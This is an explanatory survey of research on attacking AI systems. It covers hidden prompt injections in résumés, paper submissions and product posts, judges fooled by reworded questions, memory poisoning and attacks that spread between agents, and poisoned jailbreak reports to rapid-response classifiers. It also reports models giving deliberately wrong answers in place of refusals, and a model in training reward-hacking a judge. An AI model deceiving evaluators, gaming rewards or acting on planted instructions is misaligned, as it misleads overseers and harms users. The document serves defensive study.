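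The flawed answers in that test came from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which reports that some models respond to harmful requests with plausible but deliberately wrong answers instead of refusing. These answers fooled all the detectors the researchers tried that read only a model's output. Detectors that examine a model's internal activity did much better, but a company that rents a closed model has no access to that activity.

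Further training that removes a model's safety training can also make the model fabricate information. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares several ways of removing safety training from open models. After reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful compliance, models almost always made up information when asked about things that do not exist. Models fine-tuned on examples also did so often, and their general abilities declined. A short period of extra training that rewarded admitting when a request was impossible greatly reduced the fabrication. Nikolić and colleagues' fine-tuning attack appeared to reduce accuracy very little, but every question in their tests had an answer, so a model could keep its score and still invent facts elsewhere.

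### Useful to an attacker, harmful in a dataset

How useful a jailbreak is to someone seeking help with a crime depends on how accurate the answers are. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a lower score for capability gain when only some outputs work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell which ones do. Tom's Hardware reports that the Frontier Model Forum's draft gives its highest capability-gain score to jailbreaks that leave a model about as capable as one without safeguards, meaning that the jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, is near zero. On single questions, the strongest Claude configuration that Zhu and colleagues tested came close to that level. Poor answers may still limit attackers who use weak models or clumsy methods, but they are no longer a general reason to expect little misuse.

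When answers are stored in a dataset, the wrong ones do the damage, and a small relative loss of accuracy can mean many more of them. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 5.5% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, but its share of wrong answers rose from 7.6% to 12.7%, an increase of two-thirds. On CloningScenarios the share rose from 3.0% to 26.8%, roughly nine times as many errors. Wrong answers are also harder to remove than refusals, which are easy to find. A wrong answer with detailed working looks much like a right one, and the tests by Wu and colleagues show that automated judges often accept it.

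These experiments measure only the changed output, not how often jailbroken answers enter a dataset. A company that asks a model only harmless questions has little reason to jailbreak it. The risk is clearest for teams that deliberately collect harmful answers, for example to train a safety classifier or build a benchmark. Factual mistakes matter if these teams treat the answers as correct, but may not if they need only examples of forbidden content. Whether a later model learns the mistakes depends partly on the other training data. Wrong answers can also harm people directly, for example when someone follows incorrect health advice from a jailbroken model.

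The jailbreak tax is less informative about the shop that labels customer posts. A customer who hides an instruction in a post wants one particular wrong label, so the attack can succeed completely without changing the model's general accuracy.

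## Whether hidden instructions change labels and scores

Researchers test whether a hidden instruction can change a label or score by giving a model the same text with and without the instruction and comparing the results.

### Match labels on a job site

The closest published counterpart to the shop's labelling comes from the job site Indeed. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, had OpenAI models compare résumés with lists of criteria from employers. For a job with N criteria, the task was:

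(criteria, job description, résumé) → N labels, each from 0 to 4

A 0 means that nothing in the résumé suggests the applicant meets the criterion. Akdemir and Levy found real résumés on Indeed that contained instructions to an AI in tiny white text, and they prepared ten similar instructions. They put three copies of one instruction into each résumé and counted how many 0 labels changed.

The 1,200 experiments covered every combination of five models, ten instructions, twelve prompt arrangements and two output formats. Each experiment used the same 50 pairs of job and applicant, with 485 criteria in total. An attack counted as successful if the number of 0 labels fell by a statistically significant amount after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

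| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all set-ups | In the model's weakest set-up | In its strongest set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of experiments, not of résumés. With no protection in place, one instruction reduced the number of 0 labels from GPT-4.1 from 132 to none, so every applicant appeared to have at least some evidence for every criterion. Other instructions, including appeals to sympathy, made almost no difference to the same model. The strict statistical threshold probably also excluded some real effects. One experiment with GPT-4.1-mini counted as a failed attack even though the number of 0 labels fell from 128 to 88.

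The success rate of attacks depended strongly on how the developers presented the résumé to the model. When they passed it as data returned by a software tool, with no protection, 54% of attacks succeeded across the five models. Marking the résumé as untrusted content reduced this only to 48%. A general warning not to follow instructions in such content reduced it to 30%, and a statement that this particular résumé contained an attack reduced it to 22%. Placing that statement directly before and after the résumé reduced it to 12%. The rate was lowest, at 4%, when the developers kept the same statement and markings but sent the résumé as an ordinary user's message. All the attacks that still succeeded were against GPT-4.1-nano.

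The developers could use the statement on every résumé, whether or not it contained an attack. Akdemir and Levy saw no drawback for most models, though o4-mini sometimes refused to produce any labels. They did not test whether the protections made ordinary labels less accurate. They picked each model's strongest set-up after seeing the results, and nobody then rewrote the attacks to get around it, so the zeros in the table are optimistic. The experiments ran outside Indeed's live service and measured changes in labels, not in hiring decisions.

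### Giving the labels other names

Another defence changes the words the model uses for its labels. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, tested this on 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They added to each review an instruction to give the wrong label. They also gave the model a few example reviews marked with substitute labels, such as "green" for positive and "red" for negative, so an instruction to answer "negative" named a label the model was not supposed to use. The model answered with the substitutes, and software converted them back.

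The table gives the share of reviews each model classified correctly. The last column is an average over four pairs of substitutes with a natural link to good and bad.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no examples | Attack, examples with ordinary labels | Attack, examples with disguised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 85.0% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
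| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 82.5% | 89.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89.0% | 67.5% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 73.0% | 50.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.5% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 78.0% |
| Mistral Small | 91.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 87.0% | 69.5% | 79.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 89.5% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 81.3% |

The attack reduced accuracy for all nine models, by between 5.5 and 45.5 percentage points. Disguising the labels improved average accuracy for only three models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2) compared with giving examples with ordinary labels. This is a fairer baseline than the attack alone, against which the disguise seems to help GPT-4o-mini slightly (83.1% against 82.5%), though examples with ordinary labels help that model far more. Substitutes with no link to the task, such as "cat" and "dog", usually did worse, and with meaningless strings of symbols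 GPT-5 classified only 1.9% of the reviews correctly.

Li and Shan have narrowed their claims since the paper's original version. At least one pair of substitute labels beat the ordinary labels for seven of the nine models, but Li and Shan could identify the best pair only after seeing the results. They did not test the substitute labels on unattacked reviews with the same examples, so it is unclear whether a change in accuracy came from a weaker attack or a harder task. The original code and individual predictions are no longer available, and Li and Shan cannot verify exactly which models produced the figures. GPT-5's very large loss is therefore weak evidence about that model. An attacker who learned or guessed the substitute labels could also tell the model to output them.

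### Judges that mark answers

Judges can be manipulated without any instruction. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, gave a judge a question, the correct answer and a submitted answer, and asked it to output 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. Their early experiments suggested that modern models mostly resist direct instructions to award a 1, so they submitted a slightly reworded copy of the question in place of an answer. On 600 questions, this fooled GPT-3.5-turbo 61.8% of the time and o1 99.8% of the time, with five other models in between.

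These rates probably reflect the wording of the judge's instructions as much as any weakness in the models. The researchers told the judge to output 1 if the submission "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. This would explain why o1, which follows instructions more precisely, did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. A developer could write a similarly loose instruction in a real system, but correcting that one sentence might remove much of the problem.

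Liu and colleagues call this a blind attack, because the attacker does not know the correct answer. They define it as a submission for which the judge's verdict does not depend on the correct answer:

J(q, s, a) is independent of a, given q and s

Here q is the question, s the submission, a the correct answer and J the verdict. The definition suggests a test in which the judge marks the submission twice, once against the correct answer and once against a deliberately false one. An honest correct answer should pass only the first time, whereas a blind attack passes both times. With this check, o1 correctly sorted 99.1% of submissions into correct answers, wrong answers and attacks. The check did not help GPT-3.5-turbo, whose accuracy stayed at about 75%. The shop could not use the check in this form, because it has no list of correct labels.

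More recent work on school and university grading casts doubt on the idea that models now resist direct instructions. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker roughly the position of a student in an exam, who submits each answer once, does not know the questions or marking scheme in advance, and has to use the same added text in every answer. The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in four subjects and had five models mark them, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

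Li and colleagues wrote some of the added texts by hand and had another language model improve others by trial and error on a practice grader. A third kind contained many invented examples of answers that had received full marks. The researchers conclude that automatic graders remain highly vulnerable, even when developers add warnings or use a separate model to screen the answers. They count an attack as successful if the mark rises at all, which is closer to what a student wants than the loss of grading accuracy that earlier work measured. Because the rise may be very small, they also measure the average rise as a share of the available marks.

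### Hidden text in real papers and résumés

People have already tried these attacks outside the laboratory. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their own manuscripts for any AI system that might review them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, two both requests, and three a detailed outline of the praise to include and the minor faults to mention. The same search found none on four other preprint sites.

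The count of eighteen is a minimum, not an estimate of how common the practice is, because the search could find only phrases Lin already knew, in papers whose public version still contained them. An author could hide an instruction in the copy sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper. Some authors said they hid instructions to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this, because a trap would work equally well with an instruction that did not favour the author.

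Whether such instructions work seems to depend on what the reviewer asks the model for. In Lin's test they had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested a negative review or critical comments. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a larger set of experiments with 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models. The later *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) reports that carefully written instructions in those experiments could reliably change the tone of a review. Search Engine Journal reports a 2026 study from the University of Turin in which ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed 100 real papers, and hidden requests for a favourable review succeeded more than 98% of the time. These tests all examined the text of the review, and a human editor may still reject a paper that receives a glowing machine-written one.

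An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hidden instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. A filter for hidden instructions would not flag those papers.

Much better figures exist for résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector looks for text that software can read but people cannot see, such as white or extremely small text. GPT-5 then classifies the hidden text as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

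The true share could be somewhat lower or much higher. Manual checks suggested that about 86% of flagged résumés contained real manipulation, which would reduce the total to around 1,750. Zhang and colleagues still regard 1% as a lower bound, because the detector may miss some cases. They checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3% among the remaining résumés.

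In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the applicant had hidden extra skills, experience or phrases from the job advertisement rather than instructions. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but it is an invisible false claim, and applicants were hiding such text in 2019, before screening by language models was common. Instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in one of the study's two collections and 4.3% in the other, which is roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400.

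Hidden skills may work better for an applicant than hidden instructions, since they can influence any screening software, including simple keyword matching. They are also harder to detect from the text alone, because a hidden list of programming languages looks exactly like a visible one. Two widely used prompt-injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés in a test set.

The share of flagged résumés in the longer-running collection rose from 0.6–0.8% in 2019–2023 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity first encouraged applicants and later made them afraid of being caught. They had no data on hiring decisions and chose not to test the attacks on live systems, so nobody knows whether any of these applicants benefited. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, hidden self-promotion improved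 an applicant's rank when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did. Widespread use wouldn't protect the shop's labels in the same way, because each post receives its own label and one customer's attack doesn't cancel another's.

### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Wrong labels matter to the shop mainly because it trains a classifier on them. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured how much accuracy a small classifier loses when a language model supplies its training labels. The labelling errors came from the model itself, not from an attacker. The researchers used the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5.

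| Task | Trained on correct labels | On the 3-billion model's labels | On the 7-billion model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.84% | 93.33% | 92.95% |
| Product categories | 96.26% | 66.05% | 92.74% |
| Political manifestos | 83.56% | 66.02% | 71.51% |
| Offensive posts | 91.13% | 86.86% | 83.89% |

The loss depends heavily on the task and the labelling model. On product categories it was about 30 percentage points with the smaller model but under 4 with the larger one, and on film reviews it was less than 1 point with either. A larger model did not always help, as the results for offensive posts show. The two models made mistakes across the whole dataset, whereas an attacker would choose where to cause them, so these losses are a baseline for poor labelling and not a prediction of an attack's effect.

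Collecting more labels from the same model does not solve the problem. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ D(P, P_S) + E[D(P_S, P̂)]

P is the true relation between texts and labels, P_S is the relation in the language model's labels, and P̂ is the relation the classifier learns. D measures how far two probability distributions differ, and E is an average over possible training sets. More training data can reduce the second part, because the classifier then reproduces the language model's labeling more closely, but it cannot reduce the first part, which comes from the language model's consistent mistakes.

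Lu and Smith's most successful remedy was to label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and to ask a person whenever the labels disagreed. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on product categories from 92.74% to 95.14%. It would probably do less against hidden instructions, because an instruction that works every time produces the same wrong label every time, so the labels would not disagree.

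Label errors can also mislead people who draw conclusions from the data without training a model. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with small ones. In most of these cases, the models' labels failed to reveal a real effect.

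"Hacking" here has a statistical meaning, and the study includes no outside attacker. The errors came from ordinary choices such as which model to use and how to word the prompt. A dishonest researcher could exploit these choices, since selecting among the models and prompts tested could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Accurate labelling gave limited protection because the risk of error depended most on how close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, error rates approached 70%. A hidden instruction that changed only a few labels could therefore reverse a finding near the threshold, although Baumann and colleagues did not test this.

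The clearest evidence that a judge's mistakes can ruin a trained model comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying answers and receiving rewards. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which another language model acted as the judge, setting rewards by comparing answers with a reference solution. The judge rewarded empty opening phrases that promised a solution, so the model in training learned to write only those phrases, and the run collapsed.

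Nobody had planted anything in that experiment, and the model found the judge's weakness by itself. To do this, a model must produce the exploit by chance at least once, which can be very rare at the start. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 19 of 174,760 answers from an untrained starting model fitted any of 14 known kinds of exploit. Training can still amplify a rare success, particularly on hard questions where no other answer earns a reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that judges that grade mathematics without examples are easy to exploit in this way.

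### Sixty wrong labels among 10,000

Suppose the shop collects 10,000 posts in a month, 100 of them contain hidden instructions, and 60 of those instructions succeed in changing the label. The share of wrong labels caused by the attack is:

60 / 10,000 = 0.6%

A loss of this size would be hard to notice in an overall accuracy score. But suppose all 100 posts concern one product, which received 200 posts in total. For that product the share is:

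60 / 200 = 30%

The usual way of checking labels could easily miss this. An auditor who reads 100 posts chosen at random from the whole month has about a 55% chance of missing all 60. If the auditor reads ten posts about the affected product, that chance falls to about 3%. The shop does not know which product is affected, so it would have to sample some posts for every product. Comparing the new classifier with the language model's labels, as Kasliwal and Singh did at eBay, would not help, because the labels are wrong.

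One hundred attacks in 10,000 posts is a lot for customers acting separately. That 1% rate matches the overall rate of hidden text in the hireEZ résumés, but most of that text contained no instructions. If posts contained hidden instructions as often as the résumés did, the shop would receive about seven such posts a month and, with the same success rate, store about four wrong labels. Reaching 30% for one product would take somebody with a reason to target it and enough accounts to write 100 posts, such as a dishonest seller.

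None of these studies of hidden instructions trains a model on the changed labels, so the effect of the 60 wrong labels on the shop's classifier is unknown, as is the effect of a similar attack on the data used to train a safety classifier. The 140 correct labels for the product might outweigh the wrong ones. But unless the shop removes the hidden instructions before storing the posts, the same unusual wording will appear next to the same wrong label 60 times. The classifier could then learn to associate that wording with the label, and might give the wrong label to a later post containing it, even if the language model never reads that post.

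## Whether an attack persists in memory and spreads between agents

The shop's language model reads each post once and keeps no record of it, so a hidden instruction has no effect on the next post. Only the wrong label remains, and a model retrained on it may learn the error. Other systems reuse the text. An assistant may save notes in long-term memory and read them in later conversations, or one agent may use another's output as input. An attacker who has influenced one output in such a system may influence many later ones without further action.

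### Saving, retrieving and using a false memory

An assistant's long-term memory is a store of facts, preferences and summaries that software keeps outside the model and adds to later prompts. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false statement or an instruction into that store. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe how memory works in two formulas:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

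y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the existing memory, and U is the user's request together with any attached document. W selects what to save, which gives the new memory M′. In a later conversation, R retrieves the memories that seem relevant to a new request U′, and the model G writes the reply y. The attacker controls only the document, so the attack has to succeed at three steps:

1. The assistant saves the false memory. A check here could screen the text or ask the user to confirm.
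2. A later request retrieves it. The system could leave out memories that have expired or that came from an unverified source.
3. The model acts on it. The system could require a person's approval for payments, uploads and other actions that are hard to undo.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with 700 pairings of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 pairings, the attacker wanted to influence what the assistant said, such as which brand it favoured. In the other 200, the attacker wanted to influence what it did, such as where it sent files. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it managed its own memory. It also shows how often the model followed that memory in a later conversation on a related subject, once the system had retrieved it.

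| Model | Goals about speech: saved | Followed | Goals about actions: saved | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first step, saving few memories about actions, but it followed 60% of those that the researchers placed in its memory directly. All six models saved fewer false memories when a separate program selected what to keep.

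The attack's success depended heavily on the subject of the later conversation. The system retrieved the false memory for at least 90% of related requests but for only 3–18% of unrelated ones. All three steps of the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations for goals about speech and in 3–66% for goals about actions, depending on the model. In unrelated conversations, all three succeeded at most 5% of the time.

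The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, the results confirm that real products can save such memories but do not show how often they would.

One defence was an optimised standing instruction not to save memories from outside documents. It reduced the saving rate for goals about speech to 6.2% or less for every model. When the researchers rewrote the attack with knowledge of the defence, the rate stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini but rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve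 memories more readily are easier to exploit.

### A memory that already holds ordinary conversations

Many laboratory tests start with an empty memory, where a false entry has few others to compete with. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested fuller memories. They built 155 sequences of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, and ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The attack text appeared once, usually in the first task, and the researchers counted how many later tasks it affected.

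| Memory system | Later tasks affected, ordinary attack | Later tasks affected, optimised attack | Later tasks affected, memory already in use | Sequences affected at least once, memory already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

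In the last two columns, the memory began with about 50 ordinary conversations and the sequences mixed four kinds of task. Mixing the tasks explains part of the drop, but adding the conversations lowered the rate for every system compared with the same mixed tasks alone. The systems usually still saved the attack text but retrieved it less often. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which the text was retrieved fell from 55.7% to 7.9%.

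These rates look far lower than those Pulipaka and colleagues report, partly because the two studies count different things. Pulipaka and colleagues' highest figures come from a later conversation on the subject of the false memory, whereas Yang and colleagues count every later task, related or not. The last column is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one success. With Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in almost half of the sequences, although it affected only about one task in twenty.

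Deleting the original entry may not end the attack, because an agent that carries out a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, which later tasks can retrieve. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. The delay between planting an instruction and its effect also makes testing harder. One of the researchers behind a study of 2,614 simulated runs explains in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security Newswire) that some attacks looked like normal behaviour at each step and became apparent only in later interactions.

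### Messages from one agent to another

An attack can spread between agents if the first agent accepts it and includes it in a message, and the second agent treats that message as true or follows its instructions. To reduce this risk, the system can label messages by origin, give the second agent the original source for comparison, or limit what that agent can do.

Researchers showed in 2024 that a prompt could copy itself from one agent to another. After early work on email assistants, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The attack started in one agent and reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. To spread this way, it had to raise the importance score that the memory software gave it; otherwise, it died out after three turns. The simulation also let the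 attack override the agents' standing instructions, which a well-designed product would try to prevent.

In a separate test on chains of agents with different jobs, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%, but the label and a second way of marking the text together stopped all of their handwritten attacks. More recently, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's design reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

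False information can spread even when models refuse hidden instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two widely used coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They stored documents about 180 invented facts and added forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. The main agent either searched the documents itself or had to send a cheaper model to search and report back.

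With one forgery, a false note from a senior archivist, Claude Code's main model got 1 of the 180 facts wrong when it read the documents itself and 20 wrong when it delegated the reading. The figures for Codex were 0 and 44. With several forgeries combined, delegating raised Claude Code's errors from 1 to 75. The researchers repeated some of these tests with a second agent as strong as the first, and found at most one error in each. Explicit instructions to automated readers failed in every set-up they tried.

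Delegation mattered only for forgeries that a careful reader would notice. Codex's main model accepted another forgery, a false correction notice, for 172 of the 180 facts without delegation. Wang and Mannby had deliberately included signs that each forgery was false. When they removed those signs from the correction notice, both main models accepted it almost every time.

In a separate simulation, five models wrote final answers from another agent's report. When an attacker had misled that agent, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases, as might be expected given that they had no other evidence. When they could see the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials. In the coding tools, a verifier told only that the documents might be unreliable reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

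### Files that carry an attack between assistants

An attack can spread between agents through shared files, even if the agents never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person had a private assistant with its own memory, and people shared files during ordinary work. An attack in one file could enter an assistant's memory, and that memory could then influence a new file that another person's assistant read. The researchers ran 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants, each starting with one poisoned file.

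They modelled the chance that a chain of infections reaches at least h assistants as:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

S(1) is the chance that the original file infects any agent, and p is the chance that a chain continues one more step. The estimate of p accounts for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading.

| Model | Average share of assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Chains that reached a fourth assistant | p |
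|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 0.98 |

Small differences in p matter over long chains. Extending the formula to ten steps gives about 4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 83% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although no simulated chain had more than eight steps. In groups of 30 assistants with three poisoned files, the attack reached 60–80% of those running Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS or DeepSeek.

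An assistant counted as "infected" if it had stored the attacker's goal, even if it had not done everything the attacker wanted. The one direct harm was that, in the main experiments, 96–100% of infected assistants sent their users' files to an outside service, which the attacker ran to restore the attack text in each new file. This only works if assistants may upload files to unfamiliar addresses. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant software in the study, allows this by default, but a company could restrict uploads to approved addresses or ask the user first. A standard classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones.

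Every assistant in a group ran the same model, for which the researchers had optimised the attack. A real group would probably use several models, which might break some chains. The optimisation took 4,002 trial runs for Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. This expense protects against casual attackers more than against well-funded ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a similar gap between ordinary tests and a determined search. The company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, while a model trained to find attacks showed that earlier models were highly vulnerable.

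Other experiments show that an attack's spread depends heavily on the route it takes between agents. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials on OpenClaw with five models and succeeded in 63%, with chains of up to five steps. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. In *CARI* (2026), an attack passed through five successive coding agents that shared only the files they created. This shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would happen. By contrast, *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that an attack was very hard to spread through posts on a mock social network. The agents were more sceptical of posts and had many other posts to distract them, and altered copies of the attack were very likely to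 fail.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts written for this purpose among links in 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to trust or recommend the company in future.

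All 31 were real businesses seeking promotion, not criminal groups. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical. Defences that screen only outside documents would miss this method, because the request arrives as the user's own message. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would cover both this method and attacks through outside documents.

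In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler described a way to compromise Claude Code's memory that could affect later sessions and other users. The flaw has since been fixed, and the interview mentions no victims.

There is even less evidence of self-copying attacks in ordinary use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that such prompts emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, but had no effect outside simulated tools. It also cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the count doesn't show how many succeeded. An older survey on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's site, examined just under a thousand web pages and found no injection that involved serious destructive action.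 The survey searched for well-known phrases, so it would have missed less obvious attacks.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. He expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet way to keep a foothold in a system. This is one expert's judgement, and attacks would be hard to count because a planted memory can lie unused for weeks and leave no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find.

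## How false jailbreak reports can damage jailbreak detectors

A company that filters requests with a safety classifier needs to collect examples of new jailbreaks to train it, and some come from strangers. A dishonest contributor could send in a jailbreak that damages the next version of the classifier, which might then block harmless requests or let harmful ones through.

### How rapid response works

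Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed an alternative to building a filter that withstands every possible attack. The developer accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed and tries to block each new kind quickly:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that got past the classifier, for example by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model, called the variant writer here, produces many similar jailbreaks that ask for other harmful things.
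3. The developer labels the variants unsafe and adds them to the training data, alongside ordinary requests labelled safe.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and puts the new version into service.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three chat models, each protected by Meta's open safety classifier Llama Guard 2. They gave the developer's side one example of each strategy and had the variant writer attempt 1,000 variants of each example. Retraining the classifier reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions it had not seen.

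The variants account for much of this improvement. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the original examples, 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. After retraining, the classifier blocked only slightly more ordinary requests. A cheaper method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well against the original strategies but much worse against modified ones.

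Rapid response cannot stop the first uses of a new jailbreak, so Peng and colleagues recommend it mainly where a single failure does little harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the system works might exploit it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the method as one of the company's safeguards against its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one test, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises into an older and a newer half. Training a classifier on variants of the older prompts reduced the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%. Producing a new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, although deployment could add days.

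Even with no attacker involved, retraining raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more biology in general. Anthropic expected additional harmless biology examples to fix this.

Outsiders can influence what such a system learns. According to the same report, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, monitored its own traffic, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. It has more recently invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. OpenAI has described a "rapid response loop" for its browser agent, Atlas, but the attacks that prompted the update it announced came from its own automated testing. Training only on attacks from internal tests gives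 dishonest outsiders less opportunity to influence the system.

### Submissions that corrupt their own variants

The variant writer has to read each submitted jailbreak, so it may follow instructions hidden there. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the classifier. In their false-alarm attacks, the hidden instructions made the variant writer produce harmless requests chosen by the attacker. The system still labelled these requests unsafe, because it gave that label to every variant of a jailbreak. If the requests shared a feature, such as a subject or a company's name, the classifier could learn to treat that feature as a sign of danger.

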